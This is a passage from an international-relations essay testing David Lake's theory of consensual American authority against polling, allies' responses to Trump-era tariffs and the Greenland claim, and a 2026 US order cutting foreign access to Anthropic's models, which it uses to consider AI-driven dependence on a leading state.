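The polling firm Verian asked Greenlanders, "Do you want Greenland to leave Denmark and become part of the United States?" In Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025), 85 percent said no, 6 percent said yes and 9 percent were undecided. The firm interviewed 497 people online, in Danish and Greenlandic, between January 22 and 26. When asked to choose, 8 percent chose an American passport over a Danish one, according to GZERO Media's *A Greenland temperature check*.

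Another poll that month had found a majority in favor of joining the United States. EBU Spotlight points out that the firm behind it had never surveyed anyone outside the United States and ranked 249th of 282 in a rating of pollsters. The firm also polled around the time of a visit by Donald Trump Jr., which may have affected the answers.

The Verian result is strong evidence that Greenlanders oppose annexation, but annexation is at the far end of Lake's scale. Greenland already hosts an American military base under a 1951 agreement between Denmark and the United States, and a Greenlander could oppose joining the United States but accept its control over the island's defense. In the same poll, 45 percent saw Trump's interest in Greenland as a threat and 43 percent saw it as an opportunity, according to *Overwhelming majority of Greenlanders do not want to be a part of the US*.

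Verian's questions about independence come closer to the bargain Lake describes. In the survey, 56 percent said they would vote to leave Denmark in a referendum, and 28 percent said they would vote to stay. But 45 percent did not want independence if it would lower their standard of living. Some Greenlanders evidently weigh sovereignty against what they get for giving it up. Their answers show what terms they would accept, but not whether they think Denmark has a right to govern them.

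### What hostility means

The political scientists Peter Katzenstein and Robert Keohane distinguish several kinds of anti-Americanism in *Anti-Americanisms in World Politics* (2007). Liberal anti-Americans share the ideals the United States professes and accuse it of betraying them. Social anti-Americans object to features of American society, such as its weak welfare state or its use of the death penalty. Sovereign-nationalists resent American power over their own country, while radicals reject American values altogether and want them defeated.

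Two people who both tell a pollster that they have a "very unfavorable" opinion of the United States may disagree about its authority. A liberal critic might accept American leadership if the United States lived up to its principles, while a sovereign-nationalist would reject leadership even from an admirable country.

Liberal anti-Americanism seems to have grown recently. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who said that the American government respects its own people's freedoms fell from 62 to 34 percent in Germany, from 60 to 34 percent in Canada and from 76 to 51 percent in South Korea. It barely changed in Japan. Trump's talk of making Canada the fifty-first state has probably caused sovereign-nationalist hostility there too, but Pew's published questions cannot be used to tell the two kinds apart.

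Katzenstein and Keohane also distinguish opinion, which responds to what the United States does, from bias, which leads people to interpret whatever it does as bad. German attitudes look mostly like opinion. The share of Germans with a favorable view rose from 31 percent in 2008 to 64 percent in 2009, and from 26 percent in the summer of 2020 to 59 percent the next spring. Both increases followed the election of a new American president. Views that change this much within a year are unlikely to reflect a settled belief about who has the right to rule.

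In 2026 Pew asked people in 17 middle-income countries whether the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, which is perhaps the closest it came that year to asking about authority. About three quarters of Filipinos said it does. Yet 56 percent of them liked the United States, 68 percent trusted Trump and 74 percent thought the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs. They may have been thinking of interference elsewhere, or they may not have objected to it. "Interfere" is also a poor word for asking about authority, because it suggests that the United States has no right to get involved, and people who think it has that right may not know how to answer.

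### Asking about the right to command

Existing polls can refute some claims about consent, such as that Greenlanders want to become Americans. They also make it hard to describe Canadians or Germans in 2026 as satisfied parties to a bargain. But they cannot show whether people who put up with American bases think their country owes the United States anything.

A better survey question would be about a particular command. Researchers who study the police ask whether people should obey an officer even when they think the officer is wrong. Researchers who study states could similarly ask people whether their government should comply with an American request it considers mistaken, if it would lose nothing by refusing.

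An experiment could separate this sense of duty from affection. Researchers could describe the same request to a large sample of South Koreans. They would tell a randomly chosen half that it came from the United States, and the rest that it came from Australia, a friendly country that does not protect South Korea. They would tell everyone that there is no penalty for refusing and no reward for complying. The table shows invented figures for the percentage who say their government should comply.

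| Request | From the US | From Australia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a rival's warships out of Korean ports | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Change the school history curriculum | 12 | 10 | 2 |

If South Koreans simply liked the United States more, they should favor its requests on both subjects. Lake's theory predicts a large difference only on matters covered by the exchange of order for compliance, and these numbers fit that prediction. Whatever the researchers told them, respondents might still suspect that refusing a protector is risky. A second experiment could vary the stated penalty to see how much fear of punishment affects the answers. The researchers could also ask whether the United States would be entitled to punish another ally that refused, since Lake's definition of authority includes a right to enforce.

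Germany, Japan and South Korea would be good places to try this, because people there can answer freely and have lived under American protection for decades. If even their responses to requests about security did not depend on who made the request, it would be hard to argue that they had conferred authority on the United States.

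## Whether authority survives a dominant state that drops its restraint

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, but American policy since January 2025 provides a rough test. The United States put tariffs on its closest allies and laid claim to Greenland and Canada, while its army and economy stayed about as strong as before. The allies' behavior may therefore help show whether they had been responding to American power or to American conduct.

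### Why a protector has to limit itself

A state that can protect another can usually exploit it too, and it is more tempted to do so once the weaker state has cut its army and come to depend on the stronger one.

Suppose a weak state would get 60 from protection if the protector keeps its word, 10 if the protector abuses its position, and 40 if it looks after itself (all invented numbers). If *q* is the chance that the protector will keep its word, the weak state should accept when

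60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) > 40,

which means that *q* has to be above 0.6. Twenty years later it has a small army and an economy built around the protector's market, so leaving would give it only 15. It should now stay as long as *q* is above 0.1. Its trust could fall from 60 percent to 11 percent without driving it out, although it would never have joined on those terms. If it rebuilds its army and finds other customers, its outside option improves and it can again insist on a trustworthy protector.

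Lake thinks a dominant state has to show that it will not abuse its authority, for example by acting through international bodies that can refuse to support it. Such institutions are central to the political scientist G. John Ikenberry's theory. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that when a great war leaves a state far stronger than the others, it can dominate them, abandon them, or build an order they will support. To build one, it accepts rules that limit how it uses its power, and the weaker states commit themselves to policies it favors. Bodies such as NATO also give the weaker states a regular chance to influence its decisions. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which makes losing an election bearable by limiting what the winners can do.

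Restraint is also useful to the strong state. In *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry describes it as a way to gain other states' cooperation. A weak state such as Chad would gain little cooperation by offering restraint, because few states have anything to fear from it.

A weak state can accept Ikenberry's bargain without believing that anyone has a right to command it, but Lake's theory requires that belief. The two theories therefore differ on what happens when the leader breaks the rules. In Ikenberry's account, the institutions can survive for a time because members still find them useful. Under Lake's theory, subordinates could stop thinking they owe the leader anything even while they keep attending the meetings.

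Ikenberry once argued that the United States had tied itself to its allies so tightly that it could not break free, or at least that a president who tried would suffer for it. George W. Bush's presidency led him to rethink the claim that it could not break free, and the second Trump presidency is a harder test. The United States had bound itself more tightly in Europe, through NATO, than in Asia, where it preferred separate treaties with each ally. If institutions restrained it, its European allies should have fared better than its Asian ones. In 2025 the European Union, Japan and South Korea all settled for a basic tariff of 15 percent, and Trump wanted Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO. The comparison is rough, since NATO does not regulate tariffs and Japan has no territory comparable to Greenland. Still, NATO membership seems to have offered little protection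 from a president who did not value the institution.

American courts did somewhat more to restrain Trump. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorize them, but he quickly imposed a new worldwide tariff under a different law.

The United States had never shown every country the same restraint. Krugman, in *Decline and Fall of the American Empire*, praises its subtlety toward wealthy democracies but concedes that it showed little toward Mohammed Mossadegh in Iran or Salvador Allende in Chile. The international relations scholar Sophie Wushuang Yi goes further, arguing that only Washington's honesty about its behavior has changed. That argument is fair for Guatemala or Panama but much harder to accept for Denmark, because no earlier president had threatened to take territory from a NATO ally.

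### Neo-royalism

Realists and contract theorists both assume that the state is making the demands. Goddard and Newman (2025), in *Further Back to the Future*, doubt that this describes the Trump administration, which sought deals with Russia and China while it threatened the allies it would need against them. They propose an ideal type called neo-royalism, which has four parts:

- **Actors.** The main actors are cliques, small and exclusive networks around a ruler who claims unlimited authority. The Habsburgs had relatives, loyal nobles and the Fugger bank. Trump has his children, devoted officials and technology billionaires.
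- **Purpose.** The clique wants to stay on top, in both wealth and status. It treats a few rival cliques as equals and everyone else as inferior, whatever their legal standing.
- **Means.** The clique collects tribute and hands out favors. Protection becomes a private good that it can grant to one country and deny to the next, and unpredictable threats increase the demand for it.
- **Legitimation.** The ruler claims to be exceptional, and so above ordinary rules. Older dynasties appealed to God or to their blood. Trump said in his inaugural address that God had saved him to make America great again.

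The theory makes sense of some odd episodes. Qatar gave Trump a luxury jet, and Vietnam reportedly cut short its own permit procedures for a $1.5 billion Trump Organization development. Denmark had repeatedly offered to let the United States expand its military presence in Greenland, so owning the island would add little to American defenses, but taking it would show that Denmark ranks below the United States. When Trump called Canada's prime minister a "governor", Canada responded by inviting its own monarch, King Charles, to open its parliament in May 2025, which Queen Elizabeth had done only twice in her reign.

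However, much of the tribute went to the American state or economy rather than to the clique. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from certain sales in China. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion. Countries often offered both kinds of tribute. In November 2025 Swiss business leaders gave Trump a gold bar and a Rolex desk clock, and within two weeks he agreed to cut the tariff on Swiss goods from 39 to 15 percent. Swiss companies had also pledged to invest $200 billion, so we can't tell from this case which offer mattered.

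The political scientist Paul Musgrave raises a different objection in *Dual Collapse*, that someone who only wanted to skim money from American alliances could have skimmed more by preserving them. Goddard and Newman could answer that frightened clients pay more, but clients will do so only as long as they have nowhere else to go.

Stephen Walt, whose realism already allowed for threatening conduct, explains many of the same facts without cliques. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026) describes a state that tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, with allies as well as rivals. It would rather gain 5 while its ally loses 2 than gain 8 while its ally gains 10. Walt attributes the policy to Trump's own beliefs and considers it a mistake in a world with several great powers. Attributing the policy to a leader's beliefs rather than the distribution of power is a large concession for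 a realist, but Walt can still use power to explain how others respond to it.

Neo-royalism is also more an account of the authority a ruler claims than of whether anyone accepts it. Foreign leaders have competed to praise Trump, and several endorsed him for the Nobel Peace Prize. Walt thinks these rituals discourage resistance by making the ruler look wise and unbeatable. The praise is good evidence that the leaders expected flattery to help them, but we can infer little from it about what anyone believed, because Trump punished some who withheld it.

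The administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 endorsed the primacy of nations and a general reluctance to intervene abroad, neither of which is a royalist principle. It also warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" and proposed "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations". This combination fits Krasner's argument that states often profess respect for sovereignty while violating it. The proposal also resembles Lake's indirect rule, in which a dominant state works through local allies. For decades Washington's allies in Europe had included most of the governing parties, but the administration now seemed to prefer their nationalist opponents.

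### What allies conceded and what they built

Realists expect allies to resist only where they can do without the United States, while the contract view predicts that they will also sometimes refuse when refusing hurts them. In an essay on Trump's treatment of allies, David Lake warns that they may ignore American leadership, make side deals with China or even build nuclear weapons. Neo-royalism predicts that allies will court the ruler and his circle, and that those who do it well will get better terms.

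Allies did some of each.

| | Gave up or offered | New arrangements | Still relies on the US for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Dropped a tax on technology companies and many retaliatory tariffs | Joined the EU's arms program; partnership with China | Most export sales; shared air defense |
| European Union | Accepted a one-sided trade deal | Trade deals with Indonesia and Mercosur, a South American bloc | NATO's command and nuclear protection |
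| Denmark | Opened its bases to US troops in 2025 | Chose a European air defense system over the American one | Fighter aircraft, including 16 more F-35s ordered in 2025 |
| Japan and South Korea | Pledged investment | Trade talks with China | Troops and nuclear protection |

The European Union's concession shows that trade and protection had become linked. Walt reports that its leaders accepted the deal in July 2025 hoping to keep Trump's support for Ukraine. Denmark's jet order is stranger, because the United States was demanding part of Denmark's territory. The order makes sense if Denmark already flew F-35s and feared Russia, but it would have been hard to justify by trust in the United States.

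Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the fullest statement of an ally's view in his Davos speech of January 20, *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’* (Carney 2026). He borrowed a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel about a greengrocer under communism who puts a party slogan in his window every morning. The greengrocer doesn't believe it, but he wants to avoid trouble, and the system lasts because all the other shopkeepers do the same. Carney said that countries like Canada had done this with the "rules-based order". They went along, knowing that the strongest exempted themselves from its rules, because American power helped to supply open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. But great powers were now using trade and finance as weapons, he said, and "this bargain no longer works". He called negotiating alone with a hegemon "the performance of sovereignty while accepting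 subordination".

Carney's word "bargain" gives Lake some support, since Carney described an exchange of order for compliance that ended when the stronger side changed the terms. But a greengrocer who never believed the slogan was not recognizing anyone's authority. If Carney was right about the past, Canada complied out of interest and a wish to avoid trouble, as Krasner would have expected. Carney also had a political reason to describe the past this way, since he had won an election in 2025 by promising to stand up to Trump.

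Carney's actions were more cautious than his speech at Davos. A few months earlier, after the province of Ontario broadcast an advertisement against American tariffs, Trump announced an additional 10 percent tariff on Canada, and Carney apologized. Days after the speech, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff if Canada made a trade deal with China. Carney kept the limited agreement he had just reached with China but said Canada was not seeking a free trade deal.

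Europeans held out more firmly over Greenland. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his claim to the island. Denmark would not discuss giving it up, and Trump withdrew the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. Brazil also refused Trump's demand to drop the case against its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Trump imposed an extra 40 percent tariff on Brazil and later lifted part of it, after food prices rose in the United States.

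These refusals fit the realist account fairly well. The European Union is a huge market, Brazil does not depend on American troops, and both could guess that Trump might retreat if his threats became expensive at home. Canada had more to lose because it sends most of its exports to the United States. An essay in International Policy Digest takes the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that the members best able to reform an organization are often the ones best able to leave it, and applies it to the European Union, Canada, Japan and South Korea. That seems right for Europe but doubtful for South Korea, which can complain to Washington but would still have North Korea on its border if it left.

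### Authority, necessity or slow adjustment

In June 2026, Phenomenal World's *American Power* said of the United States that "its claim to legitimacy has been shredded, but its extreme authority prevails". In Lake's terms, a state in that position has only power, not authority.

Allies that still rely on the United States do not necessarily accept its leadership. Goodhart (2021) criticizes scholars for inferring that an order is legitimate when others consent to it and that it has lost its legitimacy when they revolt. By similar reasoning, Canada in 2026 would both accept American leadership and have stopped accepting it, because it still relies on the United States but has also formed new partnerships.

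A lack of alternatives explains much of the reliance. Europe cannot quickly replace American satellites, commanders or nuclear weapons, and China, the obvious rival, has not offered to take over. In *Who(se) rules?*, Aydıntaşbaş, Hass and colleagues (2026) find that China has so far failed to take advantage of American hostility to international institutions. They also find that few states have rallied to the Trump administration's version of multilateralism. That would be surprising if those states thought the administration had a right to lead.

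Slow adjustment explains much of the rest. Carney wants to double Canada's exports to countries other than the United States within ten years. In 2024, about $75 of every $100 in Canadian goods exports went to the United States. If that amount stays level and the other $25 doubles to $50, the United States will still buy 60 percent of the total. An observer in 2035 could mistake Canada's continued reliance on the American market for loyalty, even if the plan had fully succeeded.

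Authority is the weakest of the three explanations, but the evidence does not rule it out. Allies mostly resisted the United States over tariffs and territory, and kept American bases and commanders in place. A contract theorist can say that they had granted the United States authority over their common defense but never over Greenland. But the allies also needed the bases, so keeping them is weak evidence that they accepted American authority. Some of the distrust also predates Trump. In *International Legitimacy Lost?* (2018), Lake argued that American and allied interests had been drifting apart for decades and that Trump was a symptom of the problem, not its cause. If so, some of the new partnerships would have formed without him.

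Some evidence that could distinguish between these explanations will be available fairly soon. Walt expects countries that signed one-sided deals to shirk, because Washington cannot monitor dozens of them at once. Researchers could compare how fully Japan and South Korea pay what they promised under threat with how fully they kept commitments made before 2025. If the two countries deliver only what American officials check, fear or calculation is the better explanation.

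If the new president who takes office in January 2029 treats allies well and American power is unchanged, the contract view predicts that allies will accept American authority again, but slowly, because they now know how easily the limits on it can disappear. Waltz's version of realism predicts little change, while under Walt's, allies could relax once the threat recedes. Neo-royalism predicts that allies will rush to build ties with the new ruler's circle, unless the president restores older ways of dealing with them. Trade figures alone would be a poor guide, since the appeal of rival networks is hard to measure, as Drezner notes, and a government can prepare a way out years before it uses one.

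The clearest test of authority will come when some allies have alternatives to the United States. If Canada had other export markets, for example, Washington might ask it to turn down a profitable port deal with China, without threatening it or offering anything in return. If Canada agreed mainly because its cabinet thought the United States was entitled to ask, that would be better evidence of authority than anything Canada did in 2025 or 2026.

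## Whether a state dominant in AI could rule by consent

Advanced AI could leave American allies with fewer alternatives to the United States. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from the two strongest models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and lifted the restriction eighteen days later. Allied governments could do little except ask for access.

### The June 2026 access order

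On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had shared Mythos 5 only with selected organizations because it is unusually good at finding exploitable software flaws. Fable 5, a more restricted version, had been public for three days. The company could not check nationality on shared cloud servers, so it turned both models off for everyone. Earlier American export controls on AI had covered chips and related hardware. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this one as the first aimed at particular models.

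The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details but that officials seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted it.

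Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also took its case to Washington rather than to Anthropic. In *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Bertuzzi (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Matthew Newman's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

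The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its newest model to vetted partners at the government's request.

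Commentators disagree about whether Washington was targeting its allies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the cutoff as the "kill switch" that had long been feared. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis rejects that reading and considers the order a security measure that badly needed rules. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the government may have wanted to keep Fable from Americans too, and used export controls because they were the tool available. If so, Washington was not bullying its allies, though it seems to have given them little thought.

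The order is good evidence of authority, though only over Anthropic, which complied within hours with a legal command it considered mistaken. No foreign government received a command, so the cutoff shows that allies depend on the United States, but not that they think they should obey it. The cutoff isn't clearly coercion by Hurd's definition either, because Washington asked allies for nothing in return, and most foreigners had used Fable for three days at most, so losing it hardly left them worse off.

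The Commission's complaint reveals a little more. The Commission objected to how partners were treated but did not deny that Washington could restrict a dangerous model, which in Daase and Deitelhoff's terms is opposition rather than dissidence. But the EU was trying to get the models back, so it had good reason to be polite whether or not it accepted Washington's authority.

### When dependence on one state would be deep

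The cutoff did little harm in the short run because, according to AI Frontiers, a comparable OpenAI model stayed available, freely available models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American AI deeply into public services. A future cutoff could do much more harm.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is about countries that have some weight in the world but don't lead in AI. It sorts the possibilities by how fast the best AI improves and by the size of its "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. These two variables give four scenarios, arranged here as their names imply.

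| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy. The systems keep improving with huge amounts of computing power, and the companies learn to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect restrictions to become more aggressive if progress accelerates, and consider the June order an early sign of such a regime.

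Countries depend heavily on a single state in the two scenarios with a large gap. Under Tiered Access, a country in a low tier would have worse tools than its competitors, but slow progress would give it years to find a substitute. In Chokepoint World, it might have only months. Where the gap is small, a country that fails to adapt could still suffer badly, but it could buy from several suppliers, so no government could make it obey by threatening to cut it off.

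A given delay also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a free copy of the best model always appears six months late. If the best models double in ability every two years, the copy has about 84 percent of the leader's ability. If they double every three months, it has 25 percent. So the fact that open models are only months behind is less reassuring as progress speeds up.

A large lead in AI also gives power to a single state only if no other state has caught up. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China had 15 percent. If China stays close, weaker states can at least compare two offers. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) still warn in *The AI Divide* of "technological vassalage", in which access to AI depends on the whims of Washington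 and Beijing.

The proposed remedies all try to improve the outside option. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend finding a part of the supply chain that the leader cannot do without, which would help in almost any scenario and most of all in the dangerous ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concedes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can preserve a real choice if they have enough capacity, even without being self-sufficient. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes alignment with one of the two superpowers among its strategies. An aligned state would gain stability and access but would have to accept imported rules and little room for maneuver, which is roughly Lake's bargain.

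### The best case for authority

A state that led in AI could provide much of what Lake means by order. A model that finds software flaws can help a thief break into a bank, or help the bank fix them first. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and AI Frontiers considers such access essential for defense. A leading state that warned others of attacks, repaired widely used software and kept dangerous models from criminals would protect people and property in countries without strong models of their own.

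This protection would presumably also justify some commands. If thieves copied a dangerous model from a badly guarded data center in one country, every other country would be at risk. A protector could reasonably require all its allies to meet a security standard and penalize those that did not, much as merchants might accept penalties for governments that shirk an anti-piracy patrol. The same reasoning would not justify forbidding an ally's tax on technology companies. The June order arguably fell within the protector's authority, since its stated purpose was to prevent misuse. An ally could accept Washington's right to make such decisions and still object to learning of this one from the news.

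A state that leads in AI might have selfish reasons to share it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world in which AI is mainly a military advantage from one in which it is mainly an economic one. A state with a military lead can lock its systems away, but an economic lead is valuable only as AI spreads through the economy, and preferably through allied economies too. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes great powers trading exclusive access for resources and allegiance.

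Allies have things to trade at present. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Computing power is so scarce that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a direct competitor $1.25 billion a month to rent some, so European data centers would be welcome. The research group Forethought argues that the United States needs the middle powers in order to beat China, and that they should help in return for guaranteed access to the best AI. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI empires, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, write that the contest may depend less on who builds powerful AI first than on who can pay for the race. Foreign customers would help to pay, which is a reason to keep them content.

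A leading state would have difficulty making a promise of access to its AI believable. Allies might believe the promise if the leader gave up some of its freedom to act. A law could require the United States to give allied governments notice and a hearing before cutting them off. An alliance body could decide which models are too dangerous to export. Most drastically, allies could hold working copies of the models in their own data centers, where the United States could not shut them off, although each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

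Allies would also need a way to check that the leader was keeping its word. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days of the model's return that it performed worse than before. Customers cannot easily tell whether a company has weakened a model, and a foreign ministry may not be able to either. Independent testers could run the same tests on the domestic and exported versions and publish any difference.

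On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Independent checks could make a leader's promises easier to verify. But the compact is mainly about people's control over machines, and the subjects Burnham's office listed do not include access, so nothing on that list would have entitled Britain to Mythos in June. Unless the United States and China join, the compact would mostly bind countries with little advanced AI to restrain. If Washington let outsiders inspect its companies, it would accept a real limit on its power. Other governments might then comply more willingly, though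 perhaps out of respect for the rules rather than for the United States.

### The best case for coercion

All of this assumes the leader needs something from the others. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes how that need could end. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, so its advantage keeps growing until it is decisive.

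Suppose two countries' AI systems have abilities of 10 and 8, and each improves every year by 5 percent for every point of ability it already has. In the first year the leader improves by 50 percent and the follower by 40 percent. After three years they stand at about 61 and 33, so the lead has grown from 25 percent to 85 percent. This assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader and that research does not run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Segal accepts that middle powers might never catch up if systems can rapidly improve themselves, but he treats this as one possibility among several.

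Forethought imagines an America that produces 99 percent of the world's output. Such a country would hardly need Dutch chipmaking machines or European customers, so its allies would lose most of their bargaining power. Ikenberry's motive for restraint would also disappear, because the country would no longer need their cooperation. The allies would have to rely on its government's conscience or its voters to restrain it.

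A state dominant in AI might not bother to rule other states at all. If the strong state's gain from each area of policy in the earlier bargaining example fell from 12 to 2, control of even ten areas would bring it only 20. Protection costs 30, so it would not offer any. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* discusses the risk that countries end up in this position, disrupted by other people's AI and of little use to its owners. The dominant state would be neglecting these countries rather than coercing them, but they would not have consented to that either.

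Exit would also become harder. Nuclear weapons made France's exit easier, and their nearest equivalent would be a frontier model that allies built together. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Meta will also invest $125 billion in 2026, according to AI Frontiers. Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the allies could spend the whole sum and remain dependent.

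The economist Cristina Caffarra argues against the alternative of becoming indispensable to American companies. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she writes that European industry would deepen its own capture by building on their models. Her objection is strongest where switching is difficult. A factory that has rebuilt every process around a single model gives the provider much more power over it than one that can change models in a week. But the same integration might also make a cutoff do more harm to the Americans, and it is hard to know in advance which side would become more dependent.

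Easier enforcement would weaken another reason to seek consent, since a dominant state gains less from people's sense of duty when it can easily watch and threaten them. A lead in AI might give a state the kind of control from a distance that Moscow got from the Red Army's presence in Eastern Europe. In June, a single letter cut off half the world without any soldiers. But the method was very crude, since it also cut off every American customer and one of the country's most valuable companies. A government that could target a single ministry would find the power much easier to use.

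Finally, the leader's systems could influence what people in other countries want. Klaassen and Schmidt think that whoever controls the leading models gains leverage over culture and eventually over advanced thought. Suppose that for ten years an American model has drafted a foreign ministry's briefings, taught the country's schoolchildren and answered its voters' questions about foreign policy. A survey then finds that most people there think the United States is entitled to set security policy for its allies. They may have good reasons, and the model may never have favored anyone. But even if nobody planned to influence them, the survey could not show that they would have held this view without the model, just as the loyalty of East German officials who had spent years in Moscow could not show that they would have agreed with Moscow otherwise.

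### Clients who need fewer people

When a dominant state rules through local elites, those elites need their own officials and soldiers. Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argue in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could let autocrats rely on fewer such people. Gunitsky (2026) summarizes the argument in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Autocrats have usually chosen subordinates for loyalty rather than talent, because a capable general is better able to stage a coup. AI could ease this trade-off by helping autocrats watch subordinates more closely or replace them.

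Both have begun on a small scale. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials objected because it was so effective, and local governments began to abandon it in 2019. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

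Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that rulers can escape dependence this way. Someone has to maintain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that person's work. An engineer could delay an alert by a few hours during a coup, and nobody in the palace would notice. Gunitsky adds on his blog that most autocracies will have to rent their AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data center in Abu Dhabi, so Washington would have some control over the AI that protects a Gulf monarchy.

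One can infer from this that rented AI could replace other outside support for client elites in general, though that goes beyond what Gunitsky and Schneier argue about autocrats. In the earlier example of indirect rule, an allied group whose leader had a competence of 0.5 needed outside support to bring policy to the 60 it wanted. If rented AI raised the leader's effective competence to 0.75, the group would reach 60 with no other help. Adolfo Díaz needed marines in Managua, but a later client leader might need only an AI subscription, which could also enable a faction to govern when it is too small to do so today.

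A client state would also be easier to control. If an American company ran the systems that paid and monitored the client's army, Washington would have a direct link to the soldiers and could control them without relying on a family like the Somozas. Fewer people in the subordinate country would have to consent, so even the limited acceptance that indirect rule used to require would matter less.

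One reason to doubt this picture is that Chinese officials got rid of a system that threatened them, and a client's officers might do the same. Klaassen and Schmidt give another when they observe that the most durable empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites, and that the brutal ones did not last. AI may change the reasons for that pattern, but nobody has yet run a client state this way.

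### Accepting more while consenting less

The bargaining example can also show how a larger lead would affect consent. Suppose AI makes the protection better, so the weak state values order at 120 instead of 100. Suppose AI also makes attacks cheaper and causes excluded economies to fall behind, so refusing protection leaves the weak state with 25 instead of 55. The other invented numbers stay the same. For each area of policy the weak state gives up, it loses 10 and the strong state gains 12, and the strong state loses 30 by providing protection.

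| | Before the AI lead | Better protection only | Better protection and a worse alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of order | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Outside option | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| Most areas given up | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| What the weak state is left with | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Strong state's gain | 18 | 42 | 78 |

The weak state now gives up more than twice as much control as before. It would have given up two of the five additional areas in return for the better protection, even with its old alternative. It gives up the other three only because that alternative has got worse. Although it is better protected, it is left with half of what it used to have.

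The relationship would have deepened in the sense that it involved more areas of policy, more treaties or more data centers. But the weak state's acceptance of the final terms would reflect less consent, because it would have refused them if it had still been able to look after itself.

How one judges the deal depends on who made the alternative worse. If criminals and hostile governments did, the leader is offering help against a danger it did not create, as the United States did in Western Europe after 1945. If the leader's own AI did, for example by ruining the weak state's industries or making its defenses obsolete, the offer looks more like a protection racket, even if the leader meant no harm.

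Researchers would also find it harder to tell from a state's obedience whether it felt a duty to obey. When the benefits of obeying are enormous and punishment for disobeying is certain, a state that felt no such duty would behave exactly like one that did.

### The state or its companies

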